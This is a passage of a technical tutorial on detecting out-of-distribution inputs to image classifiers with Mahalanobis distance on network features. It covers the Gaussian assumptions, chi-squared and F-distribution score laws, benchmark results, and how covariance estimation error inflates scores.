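# Chi-squared scores from feature covariance for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

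## How can a model of a network's features reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data, such as photographs of a class the model never trained on. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution. Image classifiers need OOD detection because they have no output for "none of these". The last step of a standard classifier, the softmax, converts a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to one over the known classes. A network trained on cats and dogs therefore divides all its probability between cat and dog, even when the picture shows a truck, and it can assign nearly all of that probability to one label. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation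 that softmax classifiers are highly overconfident on abnormal inputs.

The detector uses features, the numbers from which the network computes its final probabilities, instead of the probabilities themselves. If the features form a regular cluster for each known class, then an input that falls outside every cluster is suspicious, whatever label the network gives it. The detector models each cluster as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest cluster, scaled by the covariance of the features. Under the Gaussian model, this score follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to set a threshold for flagging inputs.

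### A distance that accounts for correlation

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers from its input, called a feature vector $z$, with length $d$. The layer of interest is usually the penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier. In the 34-layer ResNet (a common image-recognition architecture) that Lee and colleagues used, this layer has 512 features.

For many inputs of one class, the mean $\mu$ is the average feature vector. The variance of a feature is its average squared deviation from the mean. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a $d \times d$ table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere.

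Suppose a class has just two features, with mean $(5, 5)$, variance 1 for each and covariance 0.8:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two new inputs have the feature vectors $A = (7, 7)$ and $B = (7, 3)$. Both lie $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ from the mean in ordinary distance. Checking the features one at a time doesn't separate them either, since every coordinate is exactly two standard deviations off. But in this class the two features rise and fall together, and $B$ breaks that pattern while $A$ follows it. The squared Mahalanobis distance picks up the difference:

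$$D^2(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

It comes to about 4.4 for $A$ and 40 for $B$.

To see where these numbers come from, rotate the axes. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular axes, its eigen-directions, along which the features vary without correlation; the variance along each axis is an eigenvalue. Here the axes are the two diagonals. The rising diagonal has eigenvalue 1.8 and the falling one 0.2. Both points sit at squared distance 8 from the mean, but $A$ lies along the wide axis and scores $8/1.8$, while $B$ lies along the narrow one and scores $8/0.2$. In general

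$$D^2(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\left(u_i^\top (z - \mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $u_i$ is an eigen-direction and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalue. As *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out, directions of small variance thus get a large weight.

The same quantity sits inside the Gaussian density, the function that describes how thickly a Gaussian cluster fills each region of feature space:

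$$p(z) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} D^2(z)\right).$$

Here $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues. The density depends on the position $z$ only through $D^2$, so for a single Gaussian a larger distance always means a lower density. In the example, the density at $B$ is about 50 million times lower than at $A$.

### The scoring procedure

The procedure of Lee and colleagues needs a trained classifier and its labelled training set. It involves no retraining.

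1. Run all $n$ training inputs through the network and record the feature vector $z_i$ of each.
2. Average the feature vectors of each class $c$ to get the class mean $\hat\mu_c$.
3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and pool what remains over all classes into one shared covariance matrix: $\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (z_i - \hat\mu_c)(z_i - \hat\mu_c)^\top$, where $y_i$ is the label of input $i$.
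4. Invert $\hat\Sigma$. This can fail: *Igeood* (2022), a paper on a rival detector, notes that the matrix often lacks full rank (some direction has zero estimated variance), in which case one uses a pseudo-inverse that leaves such directions out.
5. For a new input with features $z$, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest: $S(z) = \min_c\,(z - \hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (z - \hat\mu_c)$.

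A larger $S$ means a more unusual input. Lee and colleagues, and many papers since, negate $S$ and call the result a confidence score, so a larger score means a less unusual input. Each class could have its own covariance matrix, but sharing one leaves far fewer numbers to estimate and connects the model to the softmax.

### What a softmax classifier implies about its features

Why should the features of a class be Gaussian at all? Lee and colleagues argue from the form of the classifier. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of class $c$ in the data, and suppose that its features follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given $z$ is proportional to $\pi_c$ times the density of class $c$ at $z$. The logarithm of that product, apart from a constant, is

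$$-\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c \;+\; \log \pi_c.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one divides by the sum over classes. The rest is linear in $z$:

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top z + b_k)}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c.$$

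This is exactly a softmax classifier with weights $w_c$ and biases $b_c$. Lee and colleagues conclude that the features of a trained softmax network "might also follow" Gaussians with a shared covariance, but the equivalence does not prove that they do.

The converse does not hold, as *CS229 lecture 2 notes* (Chuang, 2017) explains for two classes. Suppose the only feature is a count with a Poisson distribution, whose mean is $\lambda_1$ in one class and $\lambda_2$ in the other. The log ratio of the two probabilities at count $z$ is $z \log(\lambda_1/\lambda_2) - (\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)$. This is linear in $z$, so a softmax classifier fits perfectly, even though the feature takes only non-negative whole values and so is not Gaussian. More generally, if the class densities have the form $h(z)\exp(w_c^\top z + a_c)$, with constants $a_c$ that make each density integrate to one, the common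 factor $h$ cancels and the classifier is a softmax, whatever the shape of $h$.

An OOD detector needs $h$ because it must determine whether any class has much density at $z$, whereas a classifier only compares classes with one another. But the usual training loss depends only on the class probabilities, so it does not directly constrain $h$ to look Gaussian.

Even when the Gaussian model is exactly right, a classifier's certainty can be a poor guide to how familiar an input is. If we add a second, equally common class to the two-feature example, with mean $(1, 5)$ and the same covariance matrix, the log-odds in favour of the first class are half the difference between the two squared distances, about 27 at $A$ and 62 at $B$. The ideal classifier is therefore more certain about $B$, which hardly ever occurs in either class, than about $A$, which is fairly ordinary.

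To support their assumption, Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean under $\hat\Sigma$ and compared the accuracy with that of the softmax. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Gaussian classifier got 94.1% right and the softmax 93.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two were almost equal with the ResNet (77.9% against 78.1%), but the Gaussian classifier was less accurate with DenseNet, another image architecture (74.0% against 77.6%). On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the Gaussian classifier got 63.3% right with an 18-layer ResNet, compared with 68.7% for the softmax.

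These accuracies are respectable, but they don't show whether the features are Gaussian. Accuracy depends on which mean is nearest, and a cluster can have quite un-Gaussian tails without changing that. In the published NIPS reviews (2018), one referee similarly complained that the paper had neither examined whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable nor justified giving every class the same covariance. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) later examined the assumption and found that real features violate it.

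### How to measure a detector

Some unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect than others. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for comparing detectors, near-OOD images differ from the training data only in what they depict, while far-OOD images also come from an obviously different visual domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, other small photographs of objects, such as those in CIFAR-100, are near-OOD, and handwritten digits and close-ups of textures are far-OOD. The distinction is less clear for ImageNet because its classes are so diverse. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore sorted ImageNet's OOD sets by how difficult they were for detectors in practice, so "near" partly means "difficult" there.

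Two metrics summarise performance. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. It requires no threshold, and 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Lee and colleagues report the share of OOD inputs rejected at that threshold, so their figures are converted to FPR95 below. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their "FPR@95" is the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

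### The 2018 experiments

Lee and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They tested each trained network on three OOD sets, giving 18 pairs of network and OOD set. The OOD images came from the same datasets and from shrunken copies of TinyImageNet (objects in 200 classes) and LSUN (scenes). They compared their method with the plain highest softmax probability and with ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly alters the input.

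They also added two refinements to the basic score. The first changes each pixel, before scoring, by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the distance to the nearest class. In their experiments this separated familiar from unfamiliar images better, though they did not explain why. The second combines layers. They averaged the output at the end of each block of the network down to one number per channel, fitted class means and a shared covariance there too, and summed the scores of all the layers, with weights from a logistic regression.

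For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, the contributions were as follows.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Distance score, final features only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Distance score with input perturbation | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| Distance score with combined layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| Distance score with both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

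The basic score performs better than the softmax probability but clearly worse than ODIN, and it fails to flag almost half of the house numbers. Its AUROC of 0.94 can give a better impression than that, so it is useful to look at both metrics. Most of the headline result comes from the two refinements. With both, the detector had the highest AUROC in all 18 pairs, between 0.972 and 0.999.

The refinements have settings that need tuning, though. Lee and colleagues picked $\varepsilon$ from eleven values and fitted the layer weights on a validation set of 1,000 images from each in-distribution and OOD pair, so the detector was tuned on examples from the same OOD dataset it was tested on. The NIPS referee objected that if one knows what the OOD data look like, "it's just a typical toy problem of two class classification".

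Lee and colleagues also tuned the method without OOD images, using adversarial examples instead, which are in-distribution images altered slightly to mislead the classifier. This often made little difference. For the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 against LSUN, for example, FPR95 stayed at 8.6%. But for the ResNet on CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1% against SVHN and from 9.1% to 43.4% against LSUN, where AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.823. Under the same tuning, the method still had a higher AUROC than ODIN in every pair, though the difference was small for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 against LSUN (0.823 against 0.819).

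Some of the test data were also easier than they looked. Zhang and colleagues left the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images of that period out of their benchmark because obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect. Those two sets account for 12 of the 18 pairs. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often did better than the final features on these sets. It seems plausible that the early layers were picking up traces of the resizing, though nobody tested this in these papers.

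Zhang and colleagues later retested the method on other networks, using a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They chose its settings using OOD categories that did not appear in the test. The AUROC values were much lower for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs.

| Training set | Highest softmax probability | Distance score, final features | Distance score, combined layers |
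|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.604 / 0.739 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.463 / 0.660 |
| ImageNet | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.554 / 0.743 | 0.497 / 0.675 |

The newer results use different networks and OOD sets from the 2018 ones, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the ranking has reversed. Combining layers now makes detection worse in every test, and the plain softmax probability beats both versions of the distance score. The 2018 figures are best read as a historical record of what the method could do with tuning on the target and partly flawed test images.

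Later work has mostly kept the core method without the perturbation and the layer weights, so computing the score requires no OOD examples. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) calls the approach widely adopted and defines it on penultimate features alone, with class means and one shared covariance matrix. *MahaVar* (2026) describes it the same way.

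## Why does the score follow a chi-squared distribution?

To interpret a score of 800, we need to know what scores familiar inputs usually get. If the features of a class are Gaussian and we know their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ exactly, the scores of inputs in that class follow a chi-squared distribution, which depends only on the number of features $d$.

### Whitening the features

Take an input from some class and measure its distance to the mean of that same class. The formula with eigen-directions $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ already contains most of the proof. Define new coordinates

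$$w_i = \frac{u_i^\top (z - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

This change of coordinates, known as whitening, rotates the features onto the eigen-directions and rescales each one to variance 1. The covariance of $w_i$ and $w_j$ is $u_i^\top \Sigma u_j / \sqrt{\lambda_i \lambda_j}$, which equals 1 for $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Weighted sums of jointly Gaussian variables are again Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero correlation are independent. So the $w_i$ are $d$ independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and the squared distance is the sum of their squares:

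$$D^2(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^2 \sim \chi^2_d.$$

The last step follows from the definition of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the same proof for the features of game-playing agents.

Each $w_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance $E[w_i^4] - 1 = 3 - 1 = 2$. The score is the sum of $d$ of these independent terms, so it has mean $d$ and variance $2d$.

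With two features, the chance of a score above $s$ is $e^{-s/2}$. In the earlier two-feature example, about 11% of the class would score higher than $A$ (4.4), and two in a billion would score higher than $B$ (40).

Real feature vectors are much longer. With $d = 768$, a common length in vision transformers (another image architecture), the mean score is 768 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1536} \approx 39$. For the 95% threshold, it helps that the cube root of a chi-squared variable is close to normal, a fact that scikit-learn's *Robust covariance estimation and Mahalanobis distances relevance*, an example from a software library, uses for its plots. The resulting approximation is

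$$d\left(1 - \frac{2}{9d} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{2}{9d}}\right)^3 \approx 834.$$

A score of 800 is therefore unremarkable, less than one standard deviation above the mean. A score of 900 would be very unusual.

The derivation uses the following assumptions:

- The features of the class are jointly Gaussian. It isn't enough for each feature to look Gaussian by itself.
- $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the true mean and covariance. Estimates from data change the law.
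- $\Sigma$ is the covariance of this particular class, so a shared matrix works only if all classes really have the same covariance.
- $\Sigma$ has full rank. If only $r$ directions have any variance and the pseudo-inverse leaves out the rest, the score has $r$ degrees of freedom.
- The distance runs to the mean of the input's own class, whereas the detector takes the nearest class.
- The input is a fresh draw from the class.

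The features do not have to be independent, because whitening removes their correlations. For any distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, Gaussian or not, the mean of $D^2$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$, which is $d$. The variance of $2d$ and the threshold of 834 do depend on the features being Gaussian. Checking that familiar inputs score $d$ on average is therefore a weak test of the Gaussian model. *Mahalanobis++* uses a stronger test, comparing the lengths of real feature vectors with the lengths that the fitted Gaussians predict, and finds that they do not match.

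### A thin shell around the class mean

The chi-squared law is easier to picture through the unsquared distance $D$. For 768 features, familiar inputs lie about $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ from the class mean, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. As the number of features $d$ increases, the standard deviation stays near 0.7 while the typical distance grows like $\sqrt{d}$. Familiar inputs therefore occupy a thin shell around the mean, and almost none lie near the mean itself. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) quotes figures showing that the effect is already strong in 100 dimensions, where just over 84% of samples lie at a distance between 9 and 11 and only about 0.2% lie closer than 8.

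Almost all samples lie near a shell far from the mean, even though the Gaussian density is highest at the mean, because the probability of a region is density times volume. With 768 features, the density at the mean is about $10^{167}$ times the density on the shell. But a ball with half the shell's radius has only $2^{-768}$, or about $10^{-231}$, of the volume of a ball with the full radius. The smaller volume outweighs the higher density by a factor of more than $10^{60}$.

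The shell is thin because the whitened coordinates are independent, so their fluctuations mostly cancel. Vowels also looked at a political survey with 58 questions and 6,811 respondents, and rescaled each question's answers to variance 1 but kept the correlations between questions. The average distance from the mean still grew roughly as the square root of the number of questions, but the distances varied much more than in the Gaussian case.

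The usual score doesn't detect unusual inputs that lie inside the shell, closer to the class mean than most inputs do. An input exactly at a class mean scores 0, which marks it as the most familiar input possible, although under the model such an input practically never occurs. Vowels tested this by placing 15 points very close to the mean among 1,400 points in 20 dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the 15, while a test of typicality, which checks whether a point's log density is close to the average log density, flagged them all.

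In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) show that, for a Gaussian, typicality means that $D^2$ is close to $d$. They wanted to explain why Glow, a generative model of images trained on CIFAR-10, gives *higher* densities to the house numbers of SVHN than to its own training images, yet never generates samples that look like house numbers. They conjecture that the house numbers lie in a region of high density but outside the shell. *SCOPED* (2025) also uses typicality for OOD detection, with diffusion models, a type of image generator.

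The distance score can fail in the same way. Suppose OOD inputs have the same mean as a class with 768 features, but only 90% of its variance in every direction. They score 691 on average, compared with 768 for familiar inputs, so the detector would usually rank them as more familiar than inputs that actually belong to the class. The AUROC is about 0.07. A two-sided test, which also flags scores far below $d$, would catch some of these inputs individually and many of them when they are tested in batches.

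### How far must an input move to be noticed?

More commonly, one hopes that OOD inputs lie further out. A simple model for this keeps the covariance the same and moves the mean from $\mu$ to $\mu'$. *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (2016) sets up its outliers in this way, as Gaussian clusters with their own means and the majority's covariance. The size of the move in whitened coordinates is $\delta$, where

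$$\delta^2 = (\mu' - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu' - \mu).$$

Rotate the whitened coordinates so that the whole shift lies along the first one. This leaves the length of the vector unchanged, so the score becomes

$$D^2 = (w_1 + \delta)^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_d^2.$$

The first term expands to $w_1^2 + 2\delta w_1 + \delta^2$. It has mean $1 + \delta^2$ and variance $2 + 4\delta^2$, because $w_1^2$ and $w_1$ are uncorrelated. Each of the other $d - 1$ terms still has mean 1 and variance 2, so the score of a shifted input has mean $d + \delta^2$ and variance $2d + 4\delta^2$. The score follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which depends on the length of the shift but not its direction.

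The shift therefore raises the score by $\delta^2$ on average, against background fluctuations of about $\sqrt{2d}$. Features that carry no information about the shift still add their share of noise. For large $d$ both laws are close to normal, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{4d + 4\delta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $x$.

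When $d = 2000$ and $\delta = 8$, familiar inputs score 2000 on average, with standard deviation 63, and OOD inputs score 2064, with standard deviation 65. The difference between a random OOD input's score and a random familiar input's score has mean 64 and standard deviation 91, so the AUROC is $\Phi(0.70) \approx 0.76$. This example has no estimation error. The same shift gives the following results for other values of $d$.

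| Features $d$ | Background $\sqrt{2d}$ | AUROC for $\delta = 8$ | FPR95 for $\delta = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 768 | 39 | 0.87 | 52% |
| 2,000 | 63 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 141 | 0.63 | 88% |

A shift of eight standard deviations is easy to detect if its direction is known. A detector that measured only the position along that direction would have an AUROC of $\Phi(8/\sqrt{2})$, ranking fewer than one pair in 100 million wrongly, for any $d$. The distance score loses nearly all of this advantage because it weights every direction equally.

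No score can avoid this loss if it must work for every direction of shift. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) gives the best detection rate that any test can guarantee against all shifts of a given length, and thresholding the squared distance achieves that rate. To keep the probability of detection constant as the number of features $d$ grows, $\delta^2$ must grow like $\sqrt{d}$, so the shift length $\delta$ must grow like $d^{1/4}$. With 16 times as many features, the shift must be twice as long. *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (2020) cites the same rate for the general problem of detecting a nonzero Gaussian mean. A score can beat this rate only by guessing which directions OOD inputs move in.

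Adding features can also make OOD inputs easier to detect. If an OOD input moves a little in *every* direction, each extra feature adds signal as well as noise. With a shift of 0.3 standard deviations per whitened feature, $\delta^2 = 0.09d$, and the AUROC rises from 0.67 at 100 features to 0.97 at 2,000. *Theory of high-dimensional outliers* (2019) similarly observes that outliers that deviate in a large fraction of the directions get easier to separate as the dimension grows, even when the deviations are modest. A longer feature vector therefore hurts the score when it adds many features that do not help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

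### The effect of taking the nearest class

The derivation used the distance to the input's own class mean, but a detector doesn't know the class, so it takes the smallest of the distances to the $K$ class means. Since the true class is one of the $K$, this minimum is at most the chi-squared variable derived above. Zhang, Sun and colleagues assert "without loss of generality" that the minimum is also chi-squared, but that step of their proof does not hold in general.

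Taking the minimum distance over classes can lower the false-alarm rate below its nominal value. For example, suppose two classes have a single feature with variance 1 and means 0 and 2. The 95% threshold for one degree of freedom is $3.84 = 1.96^2$. Of the inputs from the first class, 2.5% fall below $-1.96$ and 2.5% fall above $1.96$. The detector accepts nearly all of those above $1.96$ because they are close to the second mean. The false-alarm rate for this class is therefore about 2.5%, half the nominal 5%.

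For more features, let another class mean lie at whitened distance $\Delta$ from the true one, and let $g$ be the input's whitened deviation in the direction of that other mean, a standard normal variable. With a shared covariance matrix, the distances to the wrong class $k$ and the true class $c$ differ by

$$D_k^2 - D_c^2 = \Delta^2 - 2\Delta g.$$

The wrong mean is nearer when $g > \Delta/2$. This happens with probability 2.3% for $\Delta = 4$ and 0.003% for $\Delta = 8$, regardless of $d$. For a real network, the error rate of nearest-mean classification measures how often this happens. With the ResNet of Lee and colleagues, it was about 6% on CIFAR-10 test images and 22% on CIFAR-100 ones.

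The effect on the score is small even at 22%. A wrong class lowers the score by $2\Delta g - \Delta^2 = g^2 - (g - \Delta)^2$, which is never more than $g^2$. With 1,000 classes there are 999 such variables $g$, and the chance that any of them exceeds $\sqrt{20}$ is at most 0.4%. So under the model, taking the minimum almost never lowers a familiar input's score by more than 20, or about half a standard deviation when $d = 768$. The chi-squared distribution is therefore a good approximation for $d = 768$, even when classes overlap, but it can be a poor one with few features and many overlapping classes. The bound also fails if each class has its own covariance matrix, because a class with a wide spread can then be "near" almost every input.

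For OOD inputs, $\delta$ is measured from the nearest class mean. An unfamiliar input is more likely to be close to one of these means when the classifier has many classes.

### What kind of uncertainty is this?

*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019) uses the densities of features as uncertainty estimates. With a shared covariance, the distance score is equivalent to such a density. The chi-squared distribution converts a score $s$ into a measure of how atypical the features are, $P(\chi^2_d \geq s)$, which is the share of a class's own members that lie at least this far from its mean. At $d = 768$, a score of 834 corresponds to 5%.

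A score above the 95% threshold does not mean that the input has a 95% chance of being OOD, because that chance also depends on how common OOD inputs are and how they score. In the example with 2,000 features and $\delta = 8$, a 95% threshold flags 5% of familiar inputs and 26% of OOD inputs. At these rates, if 1% of all inputs are OOD, only about 5% of the flagged inputs are OOD. If half of all inputs are OOD, 84% of the flagged inputs are.

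The score is also not the probability that the predicted label is wrong. If two classes with 768 features have means 6 apart in whitened distance, an input halfway between them whose other 767 coordinates are typical scores about $9 + 767 = 776$. That score is ordinary, yet the two labels are equally likely. A strange photograph of a cat, on the other hand, can score very high and still get the right label.

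Whether an input is atypical also depends on which features one measures. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even if one knows the true density of the data, a reversible change of coordinates can reorder points by density, or even make the density the same everywhere. Linear changes don't affect the Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance matrix changes along with the features, but nonlinear changes can. So a low score means that an input is ordinary in the coordinates of this network layer, and the same input may score high at another layer.

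The score can't detect an OOD input with typical features, because it depends on the input only through $z$. If a network distinguishes cats from dogs by ear shape alone, a toy robot with cat ears gets the features of a cat, and so a cat's score. When the OOD features have the same distribution as those of the familiar inputs, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Neither a better covariance estimate nor any other score computed from the same features can help, because the network has already discarded the information that would separate the two groups.

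In other cases, the features still contain the difference, but the distance doesn't reflect it. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) points out that samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian have a typical length, but not every vector of that length looks like a sample. For example, an input could lie 27.7 standard deviations from the mean along one whitened direction and exactly at the mean along the other 767. Its score would be about 768, which is average. Checking the largest whitened coordinate would reveal the difference.

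You can't tell from poor detection alone which of these has happened. Zhang, Sun and colleagues took an agent trained on the Atari game Breakout and tested it on frames that were half from Breakout and half from another game, Asterix. With the 95% chi-squared threshold, the ordinary distance classified 50.4% of the frames correctly, barely better than guessing. When they instead estimated the mean and covariance from the most compact subset of the data, accuracy rose to 90.6%. The features of the Asterix frames did differ from those of the Breakout frames, but the ordinary covariance estimate had hidden the difference.

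## What goes wrong when the covariance is estimated from data?

The chi-squared law needs the true covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which is unknown for the features of a real network, so a detector uses an estimate $\hat\Sigma$ from $n$ feature vectors. With 2,000 features, the matrix has about two million distinct entries. An estimate from 5,000 samples can be quite accurate in any one entry and still have a badly wrong inverse, even if the features are exactly Gaussian. The error depends mainly on $\gamma = d/n$, the ratio of features to samples.

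### The law for a new input

Suppose that we know the class mean $\mu$ and estimate only the covariance, from $n > d + 1$ Gaussian feature vectors:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \mu)(z_i - \mu)^\top.$$

For a new input from the same class, let $D^2$ be the squared distance under the true covariance and $\hat D^2$ the score that the detector computes with $\hat\Sigma$. To relate the two, whiten the features with the true covariance, then rotate the axes so that the new input lies along the first one. Neither step changes $\hat D^2$, because $\hat\Sigma$ changes along with the features. The new input now has a single nonzero coordinate, of size $D$, so

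$$\hat D^2 = D^2 \cdot \left(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\right)_{11}.$$

The reciprocal of that corner entry is the variance left in the first coordinate of the training points after regressing it linearly on the other $d - 1$ coordinates. The whitened coordinates are independent, so the regression should explain nothing and leave a variance of 1. But a regression with 1,999 predictors always fits some of the noise in 5,000 points, so the remaining variance is too small, which makes the score too large.

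Let $V$ be the sum of squares that the regression leaves unexplained, which is $n$ times the remaining variance. It follows a chi-squared distribution with $n - d + 1$ degrees of freedom, one for each sample minus one for each predictor. Therefore

$$\hat D^2 = \frac{n D^2}{V}, \qquad D^2 \sim \chi^2_d, \qquad V \sim \chi^2_{n-d+1},$$

with $D^2$ and $V$ independent. The F distribution describes the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables, each divided by its degrees of freedom. In that notation,

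$$\hat D^2 \sim \frac{nd}{n-d+1}\, F_{d,\,n-d+1}, \qquad E[\hat D^2] = \frac{nd}{n-d-1}.$$

For $d = 2000$ and $n = 5000$, new familiar inputs score about 3,330 on average, with a standard deviation of 136. The 95% chi-squared threshold for 2,000 features is about 2,105, nine standard deviations below that average, so a detector using it rejects practically every familiar input.

More data lower the false-alarm rate, but slowly. The same threshold still rejects about 94% of familiar inputs with 20,000 samples and about 37% with 50,000. Even with 200,000 samples, a hundred for each feature, the false-alarm rate is 9% instead of the nominal 5%.

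Estimating the class means adds a smaller error. If class $c$ has $n_c$ training points, its estimated mean has covariance $\Sigma/n_c$, and the difference between a new input and that mean has covariance $(1 + 1/n_c)\Sigma$. Subtracting $K$ estimated means also uses up $K$ degrees of freedom in the shared covariance matrix. The average score becomes

$$E[\hat D^2] = \left(1 + \frac{1}{n_c}\right)\frac{nd}{n - K - d - 1}.$$

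With 5,000 points per class, the first factor is only 1.0002. But with 150 classes of ten points each and 768 features, familiar inputs would score 1,576 on average even if we knew the class means. With estimated means, they score about 2,180 on average, almost three times the chi-squared mean of 768.

### Why training inputs look normal

None of this shows up in the scores of the training inputs themselves. Their average is

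$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\mu) = \operatorname{tr}\left(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top\right) = \operatorname{tr}\left(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma\right) = d.$$

The average training score is exactly $d$ for any data, Gaussian or not, as long as $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse. The same holds with estimated class means. Averaging training scores therefore can't test the chi-squared model, because the result always matches the model's mean of $d$.

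The gap arises because each training point contributes to the covariance matrix that later scores it. A point that lies far out in some direction raises the estimated variance in that direction, and so lowers its own score. If a training point has score $s$, removing it from the covariance estimate changes its score to

$$\frac{(n-1)\,s}{n-s}.$$

At $n = 5000$, a typical training score of 2,000 becomes 3,333, the typical score for a new input. The formula also shows that no training point can score above $n$, however extreme it is. When $n = d$, every training point scores exactly $n$, so the scores can't distinguish unusual training points from ordinary ones.

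For Gaussian features, the variance of the training scores is about $2d(1-\gamma)$, less than the chi-squared value of $2d$. With 2,000 features and 5,000 samples, the standard deviation of the scores is 49 instead of 63. A threshold set at the 95th percentile of the training scores would therefore be slightly worse than the chi-squared threshold.

### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

Suppose every eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$ were 60% of its true value. All scores would rise by a factor of $1/0.6$, so a chi-squared threshold would flag too many familiar inputs. The ranking of inputs would not change, and neither would the AUROC. Rescaling the scores would fix the problem, as would setting the threshold on familiar inputs held out from the covariance estimate.

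Errors that differ between eigen-directions change the ranking of inputs. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) treats each term in the eigen-direction formula as a separate one-dimensional distance. If one estimated eigenvalue is far too small and another far too large, a deviation in the first direction counts for much more than an equally unusual deviation in the second.

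The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the size of these errors. Take whitened features, whose true eigenvalues all equal 1. As $d$ and $n$ grow with $\gamma = d/n$ fixed below 1, the eigenvalues $\ell$ of the estimated covariance matrix spread over the interval from $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ to $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$, with density

$$f(\ell) = \frac{\sqrt{(\ell_+ - \ell)(\ell - \ell_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\,\ell}, \qquad \ell_\pm = (1 \pm \sqrt\gamma)^2.$$

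At $\gamma = 0.4$, the interval runs from about 0.14 to 2.7. All directions should have a weight of 1, but their weights in the estimated inverse range from about 0.4 to 7.4, so some directions count about 20 times as much as others.

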